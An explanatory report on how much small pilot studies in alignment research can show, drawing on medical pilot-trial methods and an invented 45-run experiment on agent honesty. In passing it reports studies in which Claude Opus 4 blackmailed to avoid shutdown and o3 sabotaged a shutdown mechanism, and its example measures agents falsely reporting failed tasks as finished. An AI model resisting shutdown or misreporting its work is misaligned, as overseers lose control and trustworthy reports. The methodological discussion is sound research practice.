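# What small pilot studies can legitimately show in alignment research

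## What is a pilot study, and what does one look like in alignment research?

A pilot study is a small study that researchers run to prepare for a larger one. Pilots are standard in medicine, where a full clinical trial takes years and funders want some assurance that it can succeed before they pay for it. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, have adopted the term. An alignment pilot often consists of a few dozen recorded runs of an AI agent, some with a proposed safety measure and some without. Researchers may use the results to support a grant application, to plan a larger experiment, or to claim that the measure works, and each of these uses requires very different data.

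### Interventions, trajectories and arms

The safety measure in such a study is the intervention, which is any change meant to make an AI system less misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, for example by giving false information, concealing undesirable actions or resisting shutdown.

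Some interventions change the model through training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training text, and the model's misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in its agent tests to zero. Other interventions only add text to the model's instructions, without changing the model itself, and these take the fewest resources to try.

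An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a browser or a command line. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the first prompt to the last action. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes the tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in this record. The same agent can behave well on one run and badly on the next under identical instructions, so researchers repeat each task and report a misbehaviour rate, the share of trajectories in which a grader found the behaviour in question. The grader may be a person, a piece of code, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that scores the output of the first. To learn whether an intervention changes the rate, researchers compare at least two arms, or conditions, which should differ in only one respect. One arm receives the intervention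 and another, the control arm, does not.

### What medicine means by a pilot

Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, cite an average budget of just under £1.2 million for a full trial with UK public funding, and about eight years from the first preparatory work to the finished trial. At that cost, it makes sense to run a smaller study first. *Pilot Studies*, a guidance page from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), uses the definition in Porta's *Dictionary of Epidemiology*, where a pilot study is a small-scale test of the "methods and procedures" that researchers intend to use in a larger study.

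According to NCCIH, researchers should use a pilot study to find out whether they can carry out a larger study, which would then test whether the treatment works. They need to know, for example, whether enough people will enrol, stay in the study and follow the treatment. For each of these, they should set a numerical target in advance, such as at least 70% of participants in each arm attending at least 8 of 12 sessions. NCCIH advises against using the pilot as an early test of whether the treatment works, in part because the sample is too small to answer that question.

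The most influential definitions come from Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*. In a feasibility study, researchers find out whether something can be done, whether they should proceed with it and, if so, how. A pilot study is a feasibility study in which researchers carry out the future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. Queen Mary University of London's *Resources for pilot and feasibility studies* gives the example of a questionnaire in which surgeons and patients gave their views on a possible trial of hip surgery. That was a feasibility study but not a pilot, because nobody ran any part of the trial on a smaller scale. The main study, or definitive trial, is the larger study that researchers plan in advance to find out whether the treatment works.

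A good pilot usually produces a decision about design. Bond and colleagues describe a pilot for a British back pain trial in which researchers had planned to randomise whole medical practices. The pilot exposed a bias in how practices recruited patients under that scheme, so the main trial randomised individuals instead. Another pilot, on preventing falls in older people, led its researchers to drop the main trial.

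Some pilots are kept separate from the main study and their data left out of its analysis, while others are the study's first stage. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how the safety scores of six models change when software breaks their work into several steps. Before the main study of 60,112 scored evaluations, Gringras ran about 5% of the cases as an engineering pilot, used them only to check that the pipeline worked, and discarded the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) scored ten alignment papers on their research practices as the first stage of a study of at least thirty. It states that these ten are no substitute for the full sample, which will include them.

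Many studies called pilots fit neither description. Bond and colleagues found that researchers often called a study a pilot because it had limitations, such as a small sample or a short follow-up, when they had no larger study planned. In *A tutorial on pilot studies*, Thabane, Ma and colleagues (2010) list justifications they met while reviewing proposals for an ethics board, including "I have funding for 10 patients only" and "This is just a student project!"

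### Exploratory studies and demonstrations

Exploratory and confirmatory studies can also be small, and are easy to confuse with pilots. In an exploratory study, researchers look for patterns and form hypotheses. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, contrasts this with confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses that the researchers wrote down beforehand. Gringras kept exploratory work, confirmatory work and his engineering pilot separate. He ran exploratory probes with 50 cases per condition, and he acknowledges that these shaped the hypotheses of a later phase and made its results less novel as predictions.

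Few researchers are this careful, and the boundary blurs easily with AI agents. As Vaccaro points out, running one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers keep rewriting their prompts in response to what the model does. Someone who tries fifteen wordings and reports the last as "the pilot" has done an exploratory study and kept its most promising result.

A demonstration is meant to show that a behaviour can occur at all. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in a simulated setting where they could use blackmail to prevent their own shutdown, and Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, did so in 96% of 100 samples. The *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) paid between $250 and $1,000 for single scenarios in which an agent misbehaves. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow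 the shutdown. One genuine case is enough to establish that a behaviour is possible, but even a rate of 96% is no evidence about what would lower it, because that requires comparing experimental conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with past attempts to teach language to apes, urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to include proper control conditions.

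### Why first studies in alignment are small

Cost, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports similar costs of $166 to $800 for 300 web tasks, depending on the agent and the model. At these prices, 45 runs would cost about $25 to $120. Long tasks can cost much more. The simulations in *FutureSim* (2026), which replay world events to an agent, cost about $50 to $150 per run for the models with metered prices, so 45 runs would cost several thousand dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) also notes that development involves dozens of passes over the same tasks, and that one pass over an expensive benchmark can cost more than $2,200.

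Reading the trajectories can easily cost more than producing them. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) estimates that grading one short conversation by hand takes 15 minutes, so two graders paid $20 an hour would cost $10 per conversation. Grading 45 conversations of about four replies each would cost $450, and agent trajectories can be far longer. An LLM judge is much cheaper, at less than $4 for 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro*, but somebody has to check its verdicts. For *Wink* (2026), a system that steers coding agents back on course, researchers checked "tens of trajectories" by hand and found that about six in seven of those the judge had marked as recovered really had recovered.

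Short grants and small teams also play a part, as in the proposals that Thabane and colleagues reviewed, but they are becoming a weaker excuse for small studies. *Florian Dietz's Shortform* describes a small alignment experiment with 400 model calls that an AI agent designed, ran and evaluated in roughly a day, with about two hours of human input. When runs are short and a machine can grade them, researchers can now usually do more than 45.

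Anthropic's guide calls 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start, on the grounds that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. This is sensible advice for developers improving a product, but nobody yet knows whether a new safety intervention has a large effect.

### A real pilot: six models and three rules

Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested whether agents follow a simple safety rule when it gets in the way of their task. The agent had to reach a green square in a small grid world. In one arm, its instructions included one of three overriding rules: never step on red tiles, never pick up the blue key, or always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. The other arm had no rule. Potham built four scenarios for each rule, two where the agent could succeed only by breaking it and two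 where a compliant route existed. Potham ran each of six models ten times on every combination of rule, scenario and arm, for a total of 1,440 runs.

With the rule in place, average adherence ranged from 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for o4 mini. In a scenario where a safe detour was available, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 80% to 14% once the rule was on. Llama 4 Scout left the blue key alone in 95% of runs, compared with 30% for the more capable Llama 4 Maverick, but Potham attributes this to Scout's general inability to carry out the pick-up action rather than to obedience.

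Potham calls this a pilot study and names the small number of trials as a limitation. There were 1,440 trials in total, but each model met each scenario only ten times per arm. According to Potham's account in *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, the reviewers also saw it as a pilot or proof of concept, and wanted more repetitions and slight variations of the tasks, such as rotated grids. By the medical definition it is closer to an exploratory study, since the results concern the effects of the rules and not whether a larger study could run. Yet its most useful finding is the kind a pilot should produce, because it helps researchers design the main study. If they counted only broken rules, they would mistake incompetence for safety.

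### An invented example with 45 trajectories

The rest of this report uses an invented pilot as its running example. A team wants to know whether adding a paragraph of instructions makes an agent more honest about its work. Misbehaviour means that the agent reports a task as finished although a check has failed. The team writes five scenarios and runs each one three times in each of three arms. One arm receives a neutral text of the same length as the added instructions, because any extra text might change how the agent behaves.

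| Arm | Trajectories | Misbehaved | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Neutral prompt of equal length | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Intervention | 15 | 2 | 13% |

The *effect size* is how much the outcome differs between arms. Here the misbehaviour rate is 27 percentage points (four trajectories) lower with the intervention than without it, and 20 points (three trajectories) lower than with the neutral prompt.

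A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved such a figure. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval runs from about 20% to 64% for the arm without the intervention and from about 4% to 38% for the arm with it, so the two overlap. The interval for the difference between the arms runs from a 5-point increase in misbehaviour to a 53-point drop. Intervals narrow slowly as data are added. In Navaie's pilot, four of the ten papers reported worst-case results, which is also 40%, and the interval ran from 17% to 69%.

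The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention does nothing. Across the two arms, 8 of 30 trajectories contain misbehaviour. If those eight were divided between the arms at random, a split at least as lopsided as six to two, in either direction, would occur about 21% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. A p-value of 21% is often misread as a 21% chance that the intervention is useless.

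*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the true rates were exactly 40% and 13%, a study with 15 trajectories per arm would reach significance in only about 23% of attempts (using Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small tables). A difference that large would be an excellent result for one paragraph of text. All these figures treat the 15 trajectories in an arm as independent, but the trajectories come from only five scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

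A reader could take any of the following claims from the table, and each needs its own test:

- The pipeline runs: the agent gets through the scenarios, and the graders can score what it did.
- A larger study is feasible at a reasonable cost, with scenarios that provoke enough misbehaviour to measure.
- The intervention reduces misbehaviour, by whatever amount.
- The reduction is somewhere near 27 points.
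- The content of the added paragraph is responsible, and not the mere presence of more text.
- The intervention works, including on scenarios and models that the pilot did not cover.

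## What can 45 trajectories show about whether a larger study is feasible?

Researchers can learn more from 45 trajectories about whether their experiment runs properly than about how large their intervention's effect is. They can usually pool all 45 to check whether runs crash or graders disagree, but they have to estimate the effect by comparing arms of only 15 runs. Many of the problems that would spoil a larger study are common enough to appear in 45 runs.

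### Feasibility questions for agent experiments

NCCIH's guidance lists questions that a medical pilot should answer, with a measure for each. Most have a counterpart in agent research.

| Medical pilot | Agent pilot | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Can we keep participants in the study? | Do runs finish? | Runs that end without a crash or timeout, by arm |
| Can staff deliver the treatment as planned? | Does the intervention reach the model? | Runs with the right text in the model's input from start to end |
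| Can we recruit the people we want to study? | Does the agent get far enough to misbehave? | Runs that reach the point where misbehaviour is possible |
| No direct counterpart | Is the baseline rate clear of 0% and 100%? | Misbehaviour without the intervention, by scenario |
| Are the assessments too burdensome? | Can graders agree? | Trajectories on which two graders give the same verdict |
| How many people can we enrol per month? | What does a run cost? | Money, elapsed time and grading time per run |

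Researchers should count unfinished runs separately for each arm. NCCIH recommends a comparison group partly because it can reveal that more people drop out of one arm than another. Something similar can happen with agents. If the added paragraph makes the agent check its work more often, the agent may run out of time more often, and the intervention arm would lose its longest runs.

Delivery can go wrong even when the intervention is just a paragraph of text. A faulty template may put the paragraph in the wrong arm. The agent's software may also cut the paragraph partway through a run when it shortens a long conversation. A short script can catch both errors by searching for the paragraph in every request to the model.

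The baseline rate is the misbehaviour rate without the intervention. If it is close to 0%, there is almost nothing to reduce, and if it is close to 100%, the scenarios may push the agent so hard that even a useful intervention makes no difference. The invented pilot's 6 of 15 is far from both extremes, but the team should also check the rate in each scenario. If two scenarios produced misbehaviour in all three runs and the other three scenarios produced none, the total would still be 6 of 15, but no single scenario would have a usable rate.

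The percentage of trajectories on which two graders agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. In the example, 13 of the 45 trajectories contain misbehaviour, and two graders who each labelled 13 trajectories as misbehaviour at random would still agree about 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the graders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agreed on 41 of 45 trajectories (91%), kappa would be about 0.78, though both graders could still be wrong where they agree.

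A larger study takes time as well as money. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks that agents carry out with real browsers, files and command lines. The full set of tasks took 24 to 30 hours per model on three machines, an average of four to five minutes per task. At that speed, 45 runs would take three to four hours and 1,000 runs about three days.

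### Agents that fail before they can misbehave

As in Potham's grid world, an incompetent agent can look safe, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked an LLM judge to separate early failures from safe behaviour. By the judge's count, the agent failed before it reached anything unsafe in 34.8% of tasks with GPT-5 and 48.9% with DeepSeek-R1, with the other models in between. Typically it could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. In one task, a customer tried to talk the agent into an unauthorised discount, but the agent could not download the price list, so we can't tell whether it would have given in.

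Early failures can reverse a comparison between models. DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely in 32.1% of all tasks and GPT-5 in 34.3%, which makes DeepSeek-R1 look slightly safer. Among tasks where the agent got far enough to count, the rates were 62.8% and 52.6%, so GPT-5 was clearly safer. An intervention that only made an agent clumsier could also look effective, because more runs would fail early. Leaving out the early failures only partly fixes this, because the intervention may change which runs get far enough to count.

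The judge probably overcounted early failures. When human experts checked a random sample of 100 GPT-4o trajectories, they marked 20.7% as early failures, while the judge marked 42.4%. It often treated an error message as a failed task even though the agent had carried on. But even 20.7% would mean about nine wasted runs in a pilot of 45, and someone who read just a dozen trajectories would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. More capable agents should get stuck less often, but a team writing new scenarios cannot know in advance that theirs will. A pilot should catch this kind of fault, and doing so takes little effort.

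### How rare a fault can 45 runs reveal?

Suppose that a fault affects a proportion *p* of runs, and that each run is independent of the others. A single run escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in 45 runs is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. The probability falls to about 36% for a fault that occurs in 1% of runs.

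| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 15 runs | Chance of seeing it in 45 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 90% | 59 |
| 2% | 26% | 60% | 149 |
| 1% | 14% | 36% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*, as Viechtbauer and colleagues (2015) did in *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies*. In their example, researchers need a pilot of 59 people to find, with 95% confidence, a problem that affects 5% of participants. Some medical teams choose the size of their pilots this way. *Development, piloting, and evaluation of an evidence-based informed consent form*, a protocol for a German study of knee replacement patients, calls for analysing 198 participants, enough for a 98% chance of finding a problem that affects 2% of participants.

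The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs, but the team must also notice it. If the team reads only 15 of its 45 trajectories, *n* is 15 for any fault that a script cannot detect. *n* is also 15 for a fault that arises only in the intervention arm.

Some faults, such as a check that passes whatever the agent does, would also affect all nine runs of a scenario, and the team has only five scenarios in which to find one. If 5% of the scenarios the team might write had such a fault, the pilot would have only a 23% chance of including at least one. The same arithmetic applies to harmful behaviour, so a pilot in which none occurs does not show that the true rate is zero.

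### Deciding in advance when to go ahead

Progression criteria are thresholds, set before a pilot, that help researchers decide whether the problems they find are bad enough not to go ahead with the larger study. Without them, researchers can easily conclude afterwards that whatever happened was good enough. The pilot-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard for medical trials, includes an item on these criteria and notes that the UK's National Institute for Health Research expects them in funding proposals.

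Many researchers use traffic-light progression criteria. Mbuagbaw, Kosa and colleagues (2019) explain in *The reporting of progression criteria in protocols of pilot trials* that green means the main trial should go ahead, amber that it needs changes first, and red that it should not proceed. One chiropractic pilot, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, set green at 85% or more of its brain recordings being usable and red at 50% or fewer.

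The team in the invented example might write down the following criteria before its first run. The last column shows the uncertainty in a result that only just meets the "go" criterion.

| Measure | Stop | Amend | Go | 95% confidence interval at the edge of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends without a crash or timeout | 33 of 45 or fewer | 34 to 40 | 41 or more | 79% to 96% |
| Right text in the model's input throughout | None | 44 of 45 or fewer | All 45 | 92% to 100% |
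| Agent reaches the failed check | 27 of 45 or fewer | 28 to 35 | 36 or more | 66% to 89% |
| Misbehaviour without the intervention | 0 or 15 of 15 | 1, 2, 13 or 14 | 3 to 12 | 7% to 45% (for 3 of 15) |
| Two graders give the same verdict | 33 of 45 or fewer | 34 to 40 | 41 or more | 79% to 96% |
| Average cost of a run, with grading | Over $30 | $10 to $30 | Under $10 | Roughly 30% either way |

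Delivery has no "stop" threshold because a missing paragraph is a bug that the team can fix. The cost figure assumes that the standard deviation is as large as the average, which is plausible when a few runs take far longer than the rest. The example's misbehaviour counts settle only one of these criteria, the baseline rate, which is a "go" at 6 of 15. If a team published only those counts, readers could not judge the other five.

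The intervals are wide, and this is a problem even in much larger pilots. In *Sports-based mental health promotion for adolescents in rural Nepal*, the researchers wanted coaches to complete at least 75% of the planned activities in each session. Coaches did so in 146 of 191 observed sessions, or 76%. If the sessions were independent, the interval would be about 70% to 82%.

Experts disagree about what to do with this uncertainty. NCCIH advises against using any inferential statistics in a pilot, including power calculations. In *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021) accept this for clinical outcomes but not for feasibility, where the differences that matter are often large enough to detect in a small sample. Their null hypothesis is that the true rate is at the "stop" threshold, and they choose a sample size that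 gives a good chance of rejecting it if the true rate is at the "go" threshold.

Their tables show which thresholds 45 observations can tell apart. Suppose the criterion is that the agent reaches the failed check, with thresholds of 60% and 80%. If the true rate is 80%, there is a 90% chance that at least 33 of 45 runs will reach it, and a result that high would be unlikely if the true rate were only 60%. The team could therefore treat 33 to 35 as a case for minor changes and 28 to 32 as a case for major ones. With thresholds of 75% and 90%, 45 observations give only about 80% power. A single arm is much less informative, because with 16 observations the thresholds have to be as far apart as 45% and 75%. For a team limited to 45 runs, the tables are more useful than NCCIH's advice because they show which thresholds are worth setting.

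Several criteria together are harder to meet than any one of them. Lewis and colleagues recommend letting the worst result decide the overall outcome, and they calculate that three independent criteria with 90% power each have a combined power of only 73%. With five criteria at 80% power, this falls to 33%. Earning a "go" is harder still: if 90% of runs truly finish, the team has about a 53% chance of seeing 41 or more of the 45 finish in its pilot. A strict rule would therefore often hold back a workable study.

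For this reason, *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* (Mellor, Albury and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to treat the thresholds as guidelines. Under its advice, a red result is a major problem that needs urgent attention, but it ends the project only if nobody can find a remedy. This suits agent experiments, since researchers can fix most faults in software or scenarios within days. But it also gives them room to explain away a bad result, so they should at least publish the original thresholds alongside what happened.

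The decision about feasibility can depend heavily on the grader. In OpenAgentSafety's human-checked GPT-4o sample, the judge's verdicts imply that the agent got far enough in about 58% of runs, which would be a "stop" under the invented criteria. The human verdicts imply 79%, just short of a "go".

### How medical researchers use progression criteria

Most medical pilots do not state criteria. Mbuagbaw and colleagues found them in 45 of 227 protocols (20%) for randomised pilot trials published between 2013 and 2017. In *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements*, Chung, Grant and colleagues (2026) found them in 8 of 147 pilot and feasibility studies of hip and knee replacement (5%), although many of those studies were not randomised trials.

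When researchers do state criteria, they often go ahead without meeting them. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications with progression criteria, including 37 completed pilots. Only 17 of the 37 had met all their criteria, but 30 reported that a main trial was feasible or intended. In nearly all of those 30, the researchers planned to change the design, which is a legitimate response to an amber result. More worryingly, 22 of the completed pilots had an earlier protocol or registry entry without criteria, so some of the thresholds may have been written by people who already knew the results.

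Researchers who run pilots rarely conclude that the main trial is infeasible. *Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial* (Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell, 2023) reports a survey of researchers covering 89 completed pilots. The researchers judged the main trial feasible after 80 of them, 38 of those with changes, and not feasible after 5. They judged it feasible after 48 of the 55 pilots with published criteria and 32 of the 34 without, so having criteria made little difference. Only about a third of the people contacted replied, and those with failed pilots may have been less willing to do so. Even so, a reader learns little from the word "feasible" in a pilot's conclusion, and more from the thresholds and the counts.

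### Do a pilot's estimates hold up in the full trial?

The best evidence on this comes from Ying and Ehrhardt (2023), in *Pilot Trial Characteristics, Postpilot Design Modifications, and Feasibility of Full-Scale Trials*. They matched 249 randomised pilots published between 2005 and 2018, each with a later full trial by the same team, in an overlapping population and with at least one similar arm. The median pilot had 53 participants, close to the 45 trajectories in the example, and the median full trial had 264.

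The comparison between pilots and full trials covered three rates: screening success (the share of screened people who are eligible and willing to take part), enrolment (the number of people who join per week) and retention (the share of participants who complete the study). A full trial's rate counted as equivalent if it was within 10% of the pilot's, and as improved if it was more than 10% higher.

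| Rate | Pairs with data | Equivalent | Improved | Equivalent or improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening success | 183 | 35 | 54 | 89 (49%) |
| Enrolment per week | 177 | 9 | 127 | 136 (77%) |
| Retention | 238 | 138 | 56 | 194 (82%) |

About half of the full trials had a noticeably lower screening rate than their pilots (89 of 183, or 49%, though the paper prints 43%). The average rate fell only from 47% in the pilots to 41% in the full trials, but individual pairs differed widely in both directions. These differences were smaller when the pilot was larger.

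Full trials recruited faster than the pilots mainly because they had more sites. Their median rate per site was slightly lower (1.0 per week, compared with 1.2 in the pilots), so the enrolment figure is less encouraging than it looks. Only retention stayed about the same, averaging 83.5% in the pilots and 84.2% in the full trials.

These results apply to agents only by analogy, but the pattern makes sense. A team that keeps the same model, software and scenarios can expect a similar share of runs to finish. If it adds scenarios for the main study, it is like a medical team opening new sites, and it should not assume that agents will get far enough to misbehave in the new scenarios as often as they did in the first five.

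Full trials were also less likely to match their pilot's retention if the researchers had added content to the intervention or scheduled more follow-up visits after the pilot. Pilots with progression criteria were about twice as likely to be followed by equal or better screening in the full trial, but the confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 5.97. Enrolment and retention showed no such pattern. Ying and Ehrhardt tested many associations without correcting for their number, and describe these results as exploratory.

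The 249 pairs include only pilots that led to a published full trial, so they leave out projects that stopped after the pilot and those whose main trial collapsed and went unpublished. The study can therefore show how well estimates held up in projects that survived, but not how often a promising pilot came before a trial that proved impossible.

Ying and Ehrhardt note that researchers who change the design should ideally run a new pilot, but that this costs money and delays the answer. These objections are much weaker in agent research when 45 runs cost about as much as a restaurant meal and finish in an afternoon. A team can then fix the scenarios, rerun the pilot, and check the revised design against the same criteria.

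## Can a pilot show that the intervention works, or which way the effect points?

A pilot with 15 runs per arm can show that an intervention works, but only if the effect is very large. Otherwise, it usually gives only a hint of the effect's direction, and that hint is weaker than it looks. Medical researchers disagree about whether such hints should affect the decision to run a larger study, and only some of their arguments apply to AI agents.

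The calculations below again treat all runs as independent, which flatters a pilot with only five scenarios.

### What 6 of 15 against 2 of 15 can establish

The invented pilot's 27-point drop in misbehaviour has a 95% confidence interval of −5 to +53 points, where a negative number means misbehaviour increased. The added paragraph could therefore be slightly harmful, useless or very effective.

The usual formula for such an interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples but not for 15 runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and found that intervals from this formula contained the true value far less often than they should. The interval above comes from Newcombe's hybrid score method, which they mention as an alternative and which works better for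 small samples. The usual formula would give −4 to +57, so its error here is modest. Many AI researchers instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items because its intervals usually come out too narrow. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Each arm of the invented pilot has exactly 15 runs, and well under 15 scenarios.

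The p-values support a similar conclusion. The table gives two-sided results from Fisher's exact test, including p-values for two better outcomes the team might have hoped for.

| Misbehaviour with the intervention | p-value against no intervention (6 of 15) | p-value against the neutral prompt (5 of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 15 (the actual result) | 21% | 39% |
| 1 of 15 | 8% | 17% |
| 0 of 15 | 1.7% | 4.2% |

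Only a perfect score would have been significant at the usual 5% level. If the true rate with the intervention is 13%, the team would get a perfect score in about 12% of pilots. The comparison with the neutral prompt, the one that tests whether the paragraph's content matters, is even less conclusive, with an interval from −11 to +47 points.

A different test would not make the result significant. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is overly cautious in small samples, but the chi-squared test, a common and less cautious alternative, still gives a p-value of about 10% for 6 against 2.

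A p-value of 21% also doesn't show that the intervention does nothing, because a pilot with 23% power would usually miss even an effect this large.

All of this assumes that the graders counted correctly. Arawjo found that ordinary statistical tests on an LLM judge's scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. If the added paragraph makes the agent's reports sound more careful but not more honest, a judge misled by the tone would find less misbehaviour in the intervention arm. More runs would make this false result look more certain.

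Recent AI benchmarks have the same problem with sample size. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through classic behavioural experiments, including moral dilemmas that test whether they favour people who obey the law. Human participants chose the law-abiding side 68% of the time. Detecting a preference of that size with 80% power takes about fifty trials, but the benchmark uses six. With six trials, only a unanimous result would be statistically significant, and an agent that shared the human preference would produce one about 10% of the time.

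### How much is the direction worth?

Many readers would accept that 27 points is too precise but still conclude that the intervention probably helps. We can test this by assuming a true misbehaviour rate of 40% without the intervention and calculating how often a pilot of this size would find fewer cases of misbehaviour in the intervention arm.

| True rate with the intervention | Chance that the pilot favours the intervention | Compared with no effect |
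|---|---|---|
| 13% | 94% | 2.2 times as likely |
| 20% | 85% | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 65% | 1.5 times |
| 40% (no effect) | 43% | – |
| 50% (harmful) | 23% | 0.5 times |

The chance under no effect is below 50% because the two arms tie about 15% of the time. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one hypothesis over another. A favourable direction is about twice as probable if the intervention halves misbehaviour as if it does nothing. A reader who thought these equally likely before the pilot should put them at 2 to 1 after a favourable result, and a reader who started out sceptical should remain so.

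The direction of the effect alone can never be much stronger evidence than this. An intervention with no effect already produces a favourable direction 43% of the time, so even one that eliminated misbehaviour could make that outcome at most about 2.3 times as likely.

The team has somewhat more evidence than the direction of the difference. The exact counts are about three times as probable if the true rates are 40% and 20% as they are if both arms share the pooled rate of 27%, and no other pair of rates raises this ratio above about four. The intervention arm also did better than both of the other arms. This would happen about 26% of the time if the intervention were useless and about 75% of the time if it halved misbehaviour from 40%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9. All of these ratios describe the same few runs, so the team can't multiply them together.

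The same result sounds much more impressive when stated as a probability. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small evaluations, partly because these methods let researchers calculate the probability that one model is better than another. With their default assumptions, the probability that the intervention lowers the misbehaviour rate is 94%.

This number is correct given its assumptions, but the assumptions are generous. The calculation compares only "better" with "worse" and leaves out the possibility that the paragraph of instructions has no effect. It also treats every pair of misbehaviour rates as equally plausible in advance, which means expecting the two arms to differ by 33 percentage points on average. That is a reasonable default for comparing two unfamiliar models, but few people would expect so large a difference from one paragraph of instructions.

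The team can write that the result favoured the intervention, and that an ineffective intervention would often have produced a similar result. This is a reason to collect more data, especially if the intervention needs few resources and already had a good argument behind it. The team cannot write that the intervention reduces misbehaviour. Nor can it claim a 2-in-3 chance of this without defending the even prior odds used to calculate that figure.

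### The case against estimating effects in a pilot

NCCIH opposes early tests of whether a treatment works, both because the sample is small and because researchers at the pilot stage do not yet know the best way to deliver the treatment. A poor result may therefore reflect poor delivery.

Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, makes the most detailed case against using a pilot's estimated effect to decide whether to run the main trial. The simplest such rule is to go ahead if the estimate reaches the smallest effect of interest. Sim describes a planned pilot of 40 people whose researchers would go ahead if at least 15% responded to the treatment. If exactly 15% did, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 29%.

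Westlund and Stuart simulated this kind of rule in 2017, and Sim reports their results. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The smallest effect of interest was 0.25. The rule led to a main trial after 19% of the simulated pilots when the treatment had no effect, and after 43% when the true effect was 0.20. It stopped 19% of treatments with a true effect of 0.50 and 3% of those with a true effect of 0.80. One would expect these error rates with about 25 people per arm.

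Mistakenly testing a treatment further does little harm when its effect is 0.20, just below the threshold. The two errors with rates of 19% are more troubling, because they are going ahead with useless treatments and giving up on good ones.

The invented pilot would do worse. Suppose the team's smallest effect of interest is a drop of 10 percentage points. With 15 runs per arm, the intervention would have to show at least two fewer cases of misbehaviour than the control. If the true rate in the control arm is 40%, a team using this rule would approve 29% of useless interventions and reject 27% of those that halve misbehaviour.

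Sim argues that confidence intervals do not solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide how to use them. If they require the whole interval to lie above the smallest effect of interest, hardly any small pilot will pass. If they only require the interval to include that effect, a smaller pilot has a better chance of passing, because its interval is wider. Sim cites a 12-participant pilot of splints for stroke survivors, where the smallest effect of interest was a 40% difference in improvement. The intervals for four outcomes included 40%, but most also included a wide range of smaller effects. The researchers concluded that a main trial was warranted.

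Sim allows researchers to look at the estimate for "some informal reassurance" and to combine it with other solid evidence in a formal Bayesian model, but objects to using it as a criterion by itself.

### The case for accepting weaker evidence

Many researchers test for effects in pilots anyway. In *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* (2014), Lee, Whitehead and colleagues cite a survey in which 21 of 26 pilot studies did so. They agree with NCCIH that a pilot is a poor place for formal tests, but think researchers should estimate the effect and use that estimate, with a lower standard of proof.

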